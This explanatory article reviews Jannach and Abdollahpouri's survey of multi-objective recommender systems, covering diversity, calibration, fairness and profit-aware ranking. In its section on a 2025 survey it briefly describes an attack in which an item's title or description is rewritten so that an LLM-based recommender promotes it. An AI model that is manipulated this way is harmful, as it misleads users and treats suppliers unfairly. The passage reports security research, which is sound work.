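# Jannach and Abdollahpouri's survey of multi-objective recommender systems

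## What the survey is and how it classifies a recommender's goals

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items such as films, songs, products, social-media posts or hotel rooms for a user. Kowald, Yang and Lacic (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Reviews in recommender systems 2022*. The software records what people did in the past (clicks, ratings), builds a model of each user from that record, and suggests items that fit the model. One common method, collaborative filtering, finds people with similar histories and suggests what they liked. Another compares an item's features, such as a film's genre, with those of items the user chose before.

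In *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems*, Jannach and Abdollahpouri (2023) argue that most recommender research focuses too narrowly on predicting what a user will like. In practice, a recommender also has to serve other, often conflicting goals, and the survey sorts these goals into five kinds.

The article reviews other people's work and reports no new experiments. It grew out of a shorter workshop paper, *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022), which Jannach, of the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, wrote and presented in Seattle. *Frontiers in Big Data* published the extended version on 22 March 2023. Abdollahpouri works for the music-streaming company Spotify and declared this in the article's conflict-of-interest statement. There is little sign that this job tilted the survey towards the companies that run recommenders. For example, the survey includes the finding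 that Spotify's recommender reduced the overall diversity of what listeners played.

### From finding good items to predicting ratings

Researchers have mostly described a recommender's job as "finding good items" for people who face too many of them. To get a score out of that, they turned it into a prediction task. They take a file of past ratings, hide some of them, train a model on the rest, and check its predictions against the hidden part. This is offline evaluation: testing on recorded data, with no live users reacting to the recommendations. (The main alternative is an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to different versions of a system.)

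In the 1990s the usual score was the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted rating $\hat r_i$ and the real one $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat r_i-r_i|$$

A low error in predicted ratings does not guarantee a good list. Suppose a user gave one film 5 stars and another 4. A model that predicts 4.4 and 4.5 has an average error of 0.55 but puts the films in the wrong order, while a model that predicts 3.5 and 2.5 has an average error of 1.5 but gets the order right. Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, who organised a 2012 workshop, objected to measuring rating error because users receive lists of items, not predicted ratings. They argued that a measure should target the choice of items.

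Researchers have since moved largely to ranking measures. A simple example is the hit rate, which measures how often an item the user chose appears in the top ten or so suggestions. Rating error and ranking measures both measure accuracy, meaning how well a system predicts which items a user will find relevant. Jannach and Abdollahpouri count almost 30 years of increasingly sophisticated work on accuracy, all based on the assumption that better predictions make a system more valuable.

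Their counterexample is recommending the latest *Star Wars* sequel to a fan of the series. The prediction error is close to zero because the fan will like the film, but the recommendation has almost no value because the fan almost certainly knows about the film already.

The point is much older than the survey. McNee, Riedl and Konstan's *Being accurate is not enough* (2006) called the narrow focus on accuracy "misguided" and even "detrimental to the field", since the most accurate recommendations by the standard measures are sometimes not the most useful ones. They called their arguments informal, and the *Star Wars* case is also a thought experiment, so we can't tell from either how often accurate recommendations are useless. But there is reason to expect the problem to be common, because an offline test gives a recommender credit for naming items the user went on to choose anyway, and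 none for naming an item the user would have loved but never came across, since the data contain no record of it.

*Point of Interest Recommendation* (2025) makes a similar complaint about research on recommending places to visit. Optimising for accuracy favours popular places because they are easier to predict, but a traveller who wants to see the famous sights probably doesn't need a recommender. The general tendency to favour what is already popular is called popularity bias.

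Such complaints led researchers to beyond-accuracy measures. Diversity measures how different the items in a list are from one another, novelty measures how likely they are to be new to the user, and serendipity is meant to capture how pleasantly surprising they are. Jannach and Abdollahpouri still call relevance prediction a central problem, but they object to treating it as the only one.

### The definition, and a hotel site with too many goals

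In this literature, an objective is a goal expressed as a quantity that the system should raise, lower or keep within a limit. When a goal is hard to measure, engineers use a proxy, such as clicks in place of satisfaction. Jannach and Abdollahpouri define a multi-objective recommender system as "a system designed to jointly optimize or balance more than one optimization goal". This very broad definition doesn't require accuracy to be a goal or the goals to conflict, although both are true in most of the work they review.

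According to *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026), industrial recommenders, too, now have to balance more competing objectives than they once did. Early shopping sites optimised little more than click-through rate (the share of displayed items that users click), and early video sites optimised little more than watch time.

A hotel-booking site, which the survey returns to several times, shows what can compete.

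*Quality objectives* concern how good the recommendations are for users. They can apply to an individual, such as the guest who wants a cheap room near the city centre. If the guest asks for a room under $100 within 5 kilometres of the centre and none exists, the software can relax one condition and offer the closest match. Quality objectives can also apply to the whole user base, as when a company wants its lists to be more diverse on average. Most published research works at this aggregate level, and most of it trades accuracy against exactly one other measure. The usual methods are re-ranking, which reorders a list first ranked by predicted relevance so that it also serves another objective, and calibration, which matches the mix of items in a list to a target mix, usually that of the user's past choices.

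The guest is only one of the stakeholders, the people and organisations whose interests the recommendations affect. Goals that involve the interests of several stakeholders are *multistakeholder objectives*. Property owners pay a commission on each booking and want as many suitable guests as possible to see their rooms. The platform, which runs the recommender, may earn more if guests see slightly more expensive hotels. It also has to give every owner enough exposure, or some will take their listings elsewhere.

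*Time horizon objectives* involve trade-offs between short-term and long-term goals. Promoting discounted rooms makes a booking today more likely but can reduce profit. Promoting the rooms with the highest commission can make guests lose trust in the site. Some companies judge changes by one overall number, called a North Star metric, and choose one that moves slowly, such as the share of customers the company retains.

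### User experience objectives

The remaining two kinds get less attention in the research literature. *User experience objectives* concern what people see and do on the screen.

The number of hotels shown on a page, for example, involves a trade-off between completeness and overload. If the site shows only five, guests may suspect that it is leaving out options, but if it shows five hundred, they face the overload that the recommender was supposed to relieve. The right number also varies by person, since a short list will not suit "maximizers", psychologists' term for people who want to see every option before they decide. The designer faces the same trade-off within each entry when choosing how much detail to give about a room.

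Another goal is transparency. Researchers commonly believe that explaining a recommendation builds trust, and they have proposed many ways to do it. Jannach and Abdollahpouri point out that many of these proposals are complex enough to overload an average user. User controls have the same drawback. A slider for the importance of price lets hotel guests correct the system, but they also have to work out how to use it before booking a room.

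The trade-off between flexibility and efficiency arises mainly in chatbots. A guest can type almost any request, such as "somewhere quiet near the old town", but tapping a few buttons keeps the exchange shorter. In a 2020 study that the survey cites, Iovine, Narducci and Semeraro found that combining the two worked best.

That is the only comparative result the survey gives for any of these trade-offs, and there is little evidence elsewhere. Kowald and colleagues summarise a review by Benedikt Loepp of 18 papers on carousels, the rows of sideways-scrolling suggestions that Netflix and Spotify use. Loepp found little research on how to arrange carousels, even though they are common.

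User experience objectives also don't quite fit the survey's definition. A program can compute the average price of a list, but it is much less clear how it would measure a guest's suspicion that the site is hiding rooms. Jannach had noted in the workshop version that objectives at this level may be "non-algorithmic", meaning they don't belong to any particular ranking algorithm. A designer can change the number of hotels on the page without changing the ranking, so "optimization" is a loose term for this.

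### Engineering objectives

*Engineering objectives* concern the cost of building and running the system. The standard example is the Netflix Prize, an open contest to predict users' film ratings more accurately. Contestants only had to improve accuracy, but Netflix also had to consider the engineering work. It never put the winning solution into production, partly because the solution was so complex.

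Jannach and Abdollahpouri see the same risk in deep learning. A large model may do slightly better in offline tests but require far more resources to train, maintain, debug and explain. In some offline comparisons, very simple models are competitive, including one that Harald Steck called "embarrassingly shallow". However, modern deep-learning frameworks make it easy to feed many sorts of information into one model, which can make them more practical than simpler, specialised methods. Someone still has to collect that information first. A hotel site, for example, may keep its search logs, bookings, room availability and business rules in separate databases that are hard to join reliably.

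Efficiency matters more when a recommender uses a large language model, because these models need a lot of computation and storage and can be slow to answer. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In a 2024 paper, Carraro and Bridge asked GPT and Llama models to reorder lists for diversity. The models did better than random reordering, but traditional re-ranking methods offered a better balance of performance and cost. At the Chinese shopping site Taobao, engineers wanted a language model to find surprising items that shoppers would enjoy. The model was too slow to run while a shopper waited, so they had it pick good candidates ahead of time and stored the results.

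### How separate the five kinds are

Jannach called the categories "mostly orthogonal" in 2022, roughly meaning that each varies independently of the others. The phrase is gone from the 2023 article. There Jannach and Abdollahpouri write that the categories are not mutually exclusive and that in many cases the objectives depend on one another in practice. They add that a platform's own business measures will almost always be among the objectives, whatever else the system pursues. (They also renamed the fifth category, which had been "system objectives".)

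The 2022 paper also says, near its end, that the categories are not mutually exclusive, and early on that objectives often compete, so the two versions differ less than they might seem to. Categories can overlap and still be orthogonal, since a system can pursue goals of two independent kinds at once, but they can't be orthogonal if they depend on each other. The later version is more convincing on this point. For example, giving property owners exposure serves a stakeholder, but it is also a long-term objective, because owners who get no bookings eventually leave, and a quality objective, because it may mean showing a guest a less relevant room tonight. An engineer who adjusts that exposure therefore affects three of the five kinds of goal at once. This makes the scheme more useful as a checklist of things to consider than as a way to sort systems into separate categories.

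### What the survey leaves to Zheng and Wang

For the mathematics of pursuing several objectives at once, Jannach and Abdollahpouri send readers to Zheng and Wang (2022), in *A survey of recommender systems with multi-objective optimization*. The basic ideas are needed to follow almost any experiment in this area. Suppose the hotel site can show one of four lists, with made-up scores where higher is better:

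| List | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.40 |

List B beats list C on both objectives, so there is no reason to show C. The other three lists are Pareto-efficient: switching from any of them to a list that does better on one objective means doing worse on the other.

The simplest way to choose among them is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation. Multiply each objective by a weight and add:

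$$\text{score}=w\cdot\text{accuracy}+(1-w)\cdot\text{diversity}$$

With $w=0.5$, B wins with 0.60 against 0.55 for A. With $w=0.8$, A wins with 0.70 against 0.66 for B. List D never wins, because it needs $w$ below 0.625 to beat A and above about 0.714 to beat B. Zheng and Wang (2021) explain in their tutorial *Multi-Objective Recommendations* that positive weights always lead to a Pareto-efficient solution, but when the problem is not convex (roughly, when the curve of best trade-offs has a dent in it, as here), some efficient solutions can't be found with any weights. Evolutionary algorithms, which improve a whole population of candidate solutions by trial and selection, can find those as well, but someone then has to choose one solution from the set.

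Arithmetic cannot determine which weights are right. Jannach and Abdollahpouri regard choosing them as a main difficulty in practice, because different departments of a company have to agree on the balance before the calculation can start.

Zheng and Wang list six contexts in which a recommender may need multi-objective methods. Some, such as balancing several metrics or serving several stakeholders, match categories in Jannach and Abdollahpouri's 2023 taxonomy. Others are stages of the computation, such as grouping similar users before making any recommendation. Zheng and Wang have no category for interface design or maintenance costs, which gives some support to Jannach and Abdollahpouri's belief that their taxonomy was the first to cover the whole field.

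### The scheme in a later survey

In 2025, Hong and colleagues reviewed multi-objective recommenders that use generative AI, including large language models. They report the five-part scheme but don't organise their own survey by it. They credit it to Jannach's 2022 paper and cite the 2023 article only in a group with others. They take accuracy for granted and define multi-objective systems as those "achieving optimization of beyond-accuracy metrics", which is narrower than the 2023 article's definition. A booking site that weighs relevance against its commission fits the 2023 definition, but commission is not a measure of recommendation quality and has no obvious place under the 2025 survey's headings.

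Those headings are diversity, serendipity, fairness and safety, with a few smaller ones. Most fit the 2023 scheme: diversity, serendipity and fairness are quality objectives, and efficiency is an engineering one. Safety is the main addition. Hong and colleagues use the word interchangeably with "security" and cover leaks of personal data, fake ratings, poisoned training data and recommendations that manipulate users. In one attack they describe, someone with no access to the model's training slightly rewrites an item's title or description, and a recommender built on a language model then shows the item to many more people. On a hotel site, the attacker could be a property owner. Under the 2023 scheme, an owner's wish for exposure is a legitimate objective to balance against the others.

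## Balancing accuracy with diversity, novelty and fairness

To balance accuracy against diversity, a program must measure both numerically. The recommender already produces relevance scores, which can be used for accuracy. Researchers have proposed many formulas for diversity, novelty and fairness, and two formulas with the same name can rank the same recommendation lists in opposite orders.

### Measures of a good list

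Diversity is usually a property of one list. The common approach compares the items in pairs. For a list $L$ of $n$ items:

$$\text{diversity}(L)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\text{sim}(i,j)\bigr)$$

The similarity $\text{sim}(i,j)$ runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), so the formula gives the average difference between two items on the list. *Auralist* (Zhang, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2011) describes a music recommender that computes the similarity of two artists from the number of fans they share. If 100 people like one artist, 400 like another and 50 like both, the similarity is $50/\sqrt{100\times 400}=0.25$.

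*PreferRec* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of all categories that appear in the list. It doesn't measure balance, so a list of eighteen rock songs, one jazz song and one folk song scores the same as a list split evenly among the three genres.

Novelty formulas assume that the less popular an item is, the less likely the user is to know it. The Auralist team uses:

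$$\text{novelty}(L)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L}\log_2 \text{pop}_i$$

where $\text{pop}_i$ is the share of all recorded likes that go to item $i$. An artist with one in 64 of the likes contributes 6, and an artist with one in 1,024 contributes 10. Zhou and colleagues average $1/\text{popularity}$ instead, which can reverse the result. Suppose nine songs on list X have 10,000 plays each and the tenth has a single play, while all ten songs on list Y have 20 plays. By average inverse popularity X is twice as novel as Y (0.100 against 0.050), entirely because of one obscure song. By the logarithmic formula Y is far more novel.

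Serendipity is harder to measure. The Auralist formula averages the similarity between the recommended artists and those in the user's history, and counts a low average as surprising. Recommending John Lennon to a Beatles fan, for example, may be accurate but is not very surprising. The formula doesn't measure whether the surprise is pleasant, so a list of random artists would probably score well.

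Catalogue coverage, the share of all available items that appear in at least one user's list, can be very low. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested four recommenders on a catalogue of 16,404 films. The recommender with the best rankings covered only 7.4% of the catalogue when it gave each test user ten films.

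### Individual users and averages

Jannach and Abdollahpouri's distinction between individual and aggregate goals matters because a recommender can meet one kind and miss the other. If a music service gave everyone the same ten very different songs, each list would be diverse, but the recommendations would cover only ten songs in the catalogue. If it gave each listener ten songs from their own niche, coverage would be high, but each list would be narrow.

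An average diversity score can hide differences between users. A mean of 0.5 could indicate that everyone gets a moderately varied list, or that half the users get very varied lists and the other half get lists of nearly identical items. Jannach and Abdollahpouri acknowledge that the distinction between individual and average measures is less clear in practice, because researchers often set a target for each user and then report the average gap between target and list.

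### Ways of combining objectives

Zhang and Hurley (2008), in *Avoiding monotony*, set out three ways to state the problem. Write $R(L)$ for the relevance of a list and $D(L)$ for its diversity:

- maximise $D(L)$ while keeping $R(L)$ above a floor
- maximise $R(L)$ while keeping $D(L)$ above a floor
- maximise the weighted sum $w\,R(L)+(1-w)\,D(L)$

Weighting the objectives and setting a minimum for one of them can select different lists. Of the hotel site's four lists in the earlier table, D (accuracy 0.74, diversity 0.40) was Pareto-efficient, but no weights could select it. If the site instead requires an accuracy of at least 0.72, only A and D qualify, and D is selected because it is more diverse.

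When accuracy is plotted against diversity, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means moving that line outward to the last list it touches. D lies just inside the straight line from A to B, since the point on that line with an accuracy of 0.74 has a diversity of 0.42 and D has only 0.40. Whatever its slope, the moving line therefore passes D before it has passed both A and B, so no choice of weights makes D the best list. If the front is convex, meaning here that it bulges outward everywhere, every point on it is the last one touched for some slope, possibly in a tie, and can be found with some choice of weights.

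The dent matters less when the goal is an average over users. If the site shows A to 40% of guests and B to the other 60%, the average accuracy is 0.74 and the average diversity is 0.42, which is better than showing D to everybody. But each guest still sees either A or B, so the problem remains for goals set per user.

Zhang and Hurley treated recommendation as a yes-or-no choice for each item. They solved an easier version of the problem that allows fractions, then rounded the answer. On film ratings from MovieLens, their method improved both diversity and accuracy over a standard item-based recommender.

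Checking every possible list would take too long. Rampisela and colleagues calculate that there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from a catalogue of 100, and that checking 100,000 a minute would take around 323 years for one user. Most re-ranking is therefore greedy, which means the program starts with the most relevant item and keeps adding whichever candidate looks best given the list so far. In maximal marginal relevance, a version that Carbonell and Goldstein proposed for document search in 1998, each candidate's score is its weighted relevance minus its weighted similarity to the closest item already chosen.

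Suppose the list already has one Beatles song. Another Beatles song has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and a jazz song has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.1. If each score is relevance minus similarity, both weighted by 0.5, the Beatles song scores −0.01 and the jazz song 0.30, so a greedy method adds the jazz song. Greedy methods are fast, but they never undo a choice, so they can miss the best list.

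PreferRec uses an evolutionary algorithm, so nobody has to set the weights in advance. It starts with a population of lists for each user, combines pairs of lists, swaps items at random and favours lists that no other list beats. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier systems for repeating this work from scratch for every user. PreferRec trains a neural network on the results for all users and uses it to guide each new search.

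*Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (Paparella, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule for choosing one list from the final set, which is to take the solution closest to a "utopia point" with the best achievable value on every objective at once. The usual version uses averages over all users. Paparella and colleagues propose giving each user a separate ideal, for example one based on how popular that user's past choices were, and minimising the combined distance.

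The underlying recommender limits what any of these methods can achieve. In *Unveiling the Potential of Recommender Systems through Multi-Objective Metrics*, Paparella, Di Palma and colleagues (2024) trained five recommenders with 32 settings each. On MovieLens data, 22 of the settings for EASE, Steck's "embarrassingly shallow" model, were Pareto-efficient among themselves on accuracy, novelty and diversity, compared with nine for an old nearest-neighbour method. But the EASE settings covered a range only about a third as wide, so a designer who picks EASE for its accuracy has many efficient options that are nearly the same.

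### Calibration

Calibration and diversity are different goals. A calibrated list for a listener who plays only jazz would be nearly all jazz, so it would score low on diversity.

Steck gave calibration its standard form in 2018, for film genres. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, apply it to Spotify's Home page, where the items are shelves of music or podcasts. The program looks for the list $I$, of a fixed length, that maximises

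$$(1-\lambda)\cdot s(I)-\lambda\cdot \text{KL}(p,q),\qquad \text{KL}(p,q)=\sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here $s(I)$ is the sum of the predicted relevance scores of the items on the list, and $c$ is a content type, such as music or podcasts. For each type, $p(c)$ is the target share for this user and $q(c)$ is the actual share of the list, which can give more weight to higher positions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the target and actual shares match and grows as they differ more. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much calibration counts relative to relevance.

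Take an invented listener whose target is 70% music and 30% podcasts. List A is 90% music and 10% podcasts, with a total relevance of 8.0. List B matches the target exactly but has a relevance of 7.9. The divergence for A is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1}\approx 0.154$$

and for B it is 0. B wins when $(1-\lambda)\times 7.9$ is greater than $(1-\lambda)\times 8.0-0.154\lambda$, which happens once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.39.

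Relevance and divergence have different units, so that threshold doesn't mean that calibration has to make up 39% of the decision. If B had given up 1.0 of relevance instead of 0.1, $\lambda$ would have had to exceed 0.87. The formula also penalises neglecting a minority interest more than overrepresenting it. A half-and-half list misses the target by the same 20 percentage points as A, but its divergence is only 0.082. A list with no podcasts has an infinite divergence, so a working system needs a small correction. A greedy method needs it from the first item, when the list usually contains only one content type.

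### Spotify's learned target

Steck's target comes from the user's history, for example the last 90 days of listening. This assumes that tastes stay constant, but at Spotify the podcast share of listening varies with the time of day and the day of the week. Feijer and colleagues therefore choose the target with a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks an option to suit the situation and gets feedback only on that option.

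The program uses the time and the user's past listening, country and device to pick a target mix from a fixed set. It then builds the page greedily with the calibration formula and records a reward of 1 if the user engages with any shelf on the page, for example by streaming from it, and 0 otherwise. A small neural network learns from these records to predict which mix is most likely to lead to a reward. In 1.5% of cases, the program tries another mix. Mixes chosen completely at random often produced pages too far from the user's taste, so the team concentrated the experiments on mixes close to the user's historical one.

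In an A/B test against 90-day calibration, the ratio of streams to impressions (how often users play what the page shows them) rose by 36.6% for podcasts and 3.93% overall. Total minutes streamed rose by 1.28%, and the share of users who started a stream from the Home page rose by 1.54%. Feijer and colleagues don't report the test's length, its sample size or any margins of error. Spotify deployed the system in March 2025.

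The podcast ratio can rise because more people play podcasts, or because the page stops showing them to people who never do. Feijer and colleagues report higher podcast consumption but give no separate number for it, so the 1.28% rise in minutes is the better measure of how much listening changed.

The learned target also changes the purpose of calibration. In Steck's method, $p$ describes the user's own past taste and matching it is a goal in itself, whereas the bandit sets $p$ to whichever mix makes a stream most likely. The formula still balances two terms, but the bandit chooses one of them to serve a single measure, and a ten-second play counts as much as an hour's listening if both count as engagement. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that the reward captures short-term engagement and plan to add long-term satisfaction and business value.

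### Whether diversity costs users anything

Most of this work assumes that increasing diversity lowers accuracy and that lower accuracy is bad for users. Diversity often does lower accuracy in offline tests, but user studies give reason to doubt that this is bad for users.

Auralist combines three rankings of artists. One favours artists whose fans resemble those of artists the user already likes. Another promotes artists with a varied audience, and the third identifies the clusters a user listens to and looks outside them. A basic version that used only the similarity ranking was about as accurate as the best methods of the time. The full version was less accurate, and participants enjoyed its individual recommendations less, but they were more satisfied with it overall.

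In the calibration formula and others like it, $s(I)$ adds up the items' separate scores. If people can like a list more while liking its items less, that sum is a poor measure of how much they value the list.

Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) also found, in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, that diversifying lists lowered average accuracy but raised satisfaction. In *Quantitative User Perceptions of Music Recommendation List Diversity*, 92 participants rated personalised music lists and were more satisfied with the diversified ones.

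Said, Fields and colleagues (2013) tested a more extreme approach in *User-Centric Evaluation of a K-Furthest Neighbor Collaborative Filtering Recommender Algorithm*. Ordinary collaborative filtering relies on the ratings of the people most like the user, while their algorithm used the ratings of the people least like the user. It did worse offline, but 132 participants found it about as useful as the ordinary kind. A study of that size could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that the offline test exaggerated the gap, as one would expect when a test gives no credit for good items the user never came across.

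Accuracy still matters. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier user research that found it to be a primary factor in satisfaction, and they mixed in their less conventional rankings only in small proportions. These studies also measured what people said about lists they had just seen, and people might enjoy surprising recommendations less after a month.

### Popularity bias and fairness

Engineers can calibrate recommendations for popularity as well as for genre, so that if half of a user's past choices were hits, half of the new list will be hits too. Jannach and Abdollahpouri report that Klimashevskaia and colleagues tried this in a 2022 study. The calibration clearly changed some users' lists, but it reduced popularity bias across the whole user base less than expected.

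One likely reason is that most people choose mostly popular items. Calibration can remove the extra popularity that a recommender adds, but it reproduces the share of popular items in users' histories. It also doesn't determine which items fill the niche share, so everyone could be shown the same few.

Jannach and Abdollahpouri question whether popularity bias is unfair. They complain that researchers often choose a fairness measure with little or no explanation of why it matters in practice. In some papers, including their own earlier work, "fair" means little more than "less biased towards popular items". Researchers usually push recommendations towards a target distribution that they assume is right. Jannach and Abdollahpouri ask why a system should be morally required to show unpopular items more often. Many of those items may be unpopular because they are bad, and users may not think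 it fair to be shown them.

There is a good reply, and part of it comes from Abdollahpouri's own research. In a 2019 study of film recommendations, Abdollahpouri and colleagues found that the users with the least mainstream tastes got the worst recommendations. Kowald and colleagues found much the same for music in 2020. Here the unfairness is to people, and it doesn't depend on whether obscure films deserve an audience. But it justifies a narrower remedy than many fairness measures call for: show niche items to the people who like them. It gives no reason to show them to everyone else. (Suppliers have their own interest in exposure, which is a different argument.)

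In a 2026 paper, Rampisela and colleagues tested four recommenders, each with and without three kinds of re-ranking, on six datasets. They use "fairness" to mean how evenly a system spreads exposure over individual items. The best model for relevance was not the best for fairness on any of the datasets.

A recommender can gain some fairness with little loss of accuracy. On music data from Last.fm, the most accurate model scored 0.261 on a standard ranking measure, with a Gini index of 0.872 (0 means that every item gets equal exposure, and 1 that a single item gets it all). One re-ranking method swapped over-exposed items for under-exposed ones, starting with the swaps that reduced predicted relevance the least. It lowered the Gini index to 0.840 and accuracy to 0.252. A blunter method, which merged the relevance ranking with one that put rarely shown items first, lowered the Gini index to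 0.748, about four times as large a drop, but cut accuracy to 0.170, about ten times as large a loss.

To see how much of the conflict is unavoidable, Rampisela and colleagues also built lists using the test answers. They started from the most relevant lists possible and replaced over-exposed items step by step. On a video dataset and a joke dataset, some lists came close to the maximum for both relevance and fairness by most measures. Users in those datasets had few relevant items each, so the program could fill the remaining places with any item. The result shows that relevance and fairness need not conflict, but not that any current system can achieve both, because a real recommender doesn't have the test answers.

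The paper also warns against averaging the two scores. Suppose three models score 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 on relevance and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on fairness. The averages are 0.52, 0.565 and 0.61, which rank the models in the same order as fairness alone because the fairness scores vary more. Rampisela and colleagues instead measure each model's distance from a chosen point on the front of best possible trade-offs. In tests with artificial recommendations, the two methods disagreed about the best model 74% of the time.

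Their method makes the comparison sounder, but it doesn't answer the survey's question. A system gets a perfect fairness score when every item appears equally often, however bad some of the items are. Other measures come closer by accounting for relevance, for instance by requiring equal exposure only for relevant items. Rampisela and colleagues tested five of these, and they did not all rank the same model first.

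## Balancing users' interests with those of platforms and suppliers

Diversity, novelty and calibration mostly describe how good a list is for the user. But recommendations also affect suppliers, such as hotel owners and musicians, and the platform's own income. In *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues focus on users, suppliers and the platform, out of many possible stakeholders. They warn against treating any of these three as a single entity, since departments of one company may disagree and an algorithm can serve some users worse than others.

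### Where interests conflict

On a hotel-booking site, much of the conflict is about money. According to *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019), guests want the lowest price, owners want the highest price and the lowest commission, and the platform wants the highest commission at which guests will still book.

Hotel owners also compete with each other for space in the recommendations. Suppose a site lists 1,000 hotels, handles 5,000 searches a day and shows ten hotels per search, which makes 50,000 places. Guaranteeing every hotel 20 appearances a day takes up 20,000 of them, or 40%, and some of those will go to hotels that don't suit the guest. *Equity by Design* (2026) points out that some groups of users can be systematically harder to serve, so the unsuitable recommendations may affect some users more than others. Job sites can face a stricter requirement.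 Jannach and Abdollahpouri note that a site may have to ensure a minimum number of relevant views for each advertisement an employer has paid for.

Dating and job sites recommend people to people, so a match needs the agreement of both sides. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of liking one person, who has only a 10% chance of liking the user back, while with another person the chance is 50% each way. If the chances are independent, the first pair has a 9% chance of a match and the second 25%, even though the user would prefer the first person. If a site recommends its most attractive members to everyone, they may also get so many messages that they leave. Each extra applicant for a job makes it harder for the others to get, whereas a song remains available however many listeners it is recommended to. A dating site's interests can also conflict with its users' interests, since a couple who meet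 there no longer need the site.

When three friends choose a film together, they all have to accept the same recommendation. Suppose they would rate one film 5, 5 and 1, and another 3, 4 and 3. The first has the higher average (3.67 against 3.33), but the second ranks higher under a "least misery" rule, which ranks films by their lowest rating. The conflict is only between members of the group, so the software can treat them as one user with combined tastes. This doesn't work for a marketplace, where giving one hotel a place in the recommendations takes that place from another.

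### Ranking by profit

Researchers have published at least 135 papers on recommenders that pursue a company's economic goals directly, for example by taking prices and profits into account. Jannach and Adomavicius (2017), in *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, illustrate the basic trade-off with a simulation. They gave each film in MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings, a random profit between $0 and $4, averaging $2. A standard algorithm predicted each user's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The program then re-ranked the films by profit, but only films with a predicted rating above a chosen threshold could enter a user's top ten.

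In the first version, every user buys one film from the list. Ranking by relevance alone earns slightly over $2 per user, as expected when profits are random. With a threshold of about 4.5, average profit rises to about $3 with very little loss of accuracy. With a threshold of 4, profit rises by more than 80% and accuracy falls by less than 10%. The company has little reason to stop lowering the threshold, because users in this version buy something however poor the list is.

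In the second version, users are less likely to buy less relevant films. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the formula for the probability $p$ of buying a film with predicted rating $r$:

$$p=0.1\times e^{-1.5(5-r)}$$

In Jannach and Adomavicius's simulation, a film with a predicted rating of 5 has a 10% chance of selling, one with 4.5 has a 4.7% chance, and one with 4 has a 2.2% chance. A film rated 4.7 that makes $2 profit per sale therefore has an expected profit of about 13 cents. Replacing it with a film rated 4.5 that makes $4 raises that to 19 cents, but a $4-profit film rated 4 would bring in only 9 cents. Total profit peaks when the minimum predicted rating is set at about 4.5. A higher minimum leaves too few profitable films to choose from, and a lower one allows films that too few people buy. Ranking by relevance alone earns $1.30, less than any of the profit-aware settings they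 show.

They acknowledge that the profits are synthetic and the purchase behaviour is highly simplified, but still call the results "strong indicators" of economic potential. That seems too strong, since the size of the gain depends on numbers they made up. If the 1.5 in the formula were 3, the $4 film rated 4.5 would be worth 8.9 cents and the $2 film rated 4.7 would be worth 8.1, so the swap would gain almost nothing. Also, because the profits are random, plenty of films are both relevant and profitable. In a real catalogue, the films people most want may be the ones that cost the company most. Netflix, for example, once filtered expensive new releases out of its recommendations.

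A real platform also has to decide how to combine relevance with profit. The obvious method is to multiply each hotel's chance of being booked by the commission and rank by the result. But booking chances are much harder to predict accurately than the order of a list, and a higher price raises the commission while making a booking less likely. Nguyen and colleagues therefore developed a method for hotel data from the travel company Expedia that adjusts the existing ranking. It scores each hotel by a weighted combination of relevance, price and percentage commission, and penalises large departures from the original order. The penalty uses the Kendall tau correlation:

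$$K=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of hotels, $n_c$ is the number of pairs that keep their order and $n_d$ the number that swap. If two neighbours in a list of four change places, five of the six pairs keep their order, and $K$ is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. On the Expedia data, this method gave a better trade-off between bookings and margin than one based on hand-written business rules.

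All these calculations credit the recommender with the whole profit from a sale. The marketing researcher Anand Bodapati objected that a company should also ask what the customer would have done without the recommendation. If a guest would have booked a hotel anyway, recommending it earns nothing extra and uses up a place on the page.

### Two tests of whether customers mind

Simulations can't show how people react to a list chosen partly for profit. In *Movie Recommender System for Profit Maximization*, Azaria, Hassidim and colleagues (2013) recruited 215 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each chose 12 favourite films from a list of 120, then received ten recommendations from a catalogue of 16,327.

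One experiment tested a "hidden agenda" by giving every film a secret value between 0.1 and 1 for how much the company wanted people to watch it. A subscription service might prefer films with lower licence fees, for example. The team first found that people's willingness to watch a film fell slowly with its rank in an ordinary recommender, from about 69% for the top film to 54% for the 91st, so the program could go far down the list for films the company liked. The program then multiplied each film's predicted chance of acceptance by its secret value and showed the ten films with the highest results. The average value gained per film rose by 57%, from 0.436 to 0.684. The share of films that people wanted to watch fell from 76.8% to 69.8%, and the average rating of the list fell from 4.13 to 3.83 out of 5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

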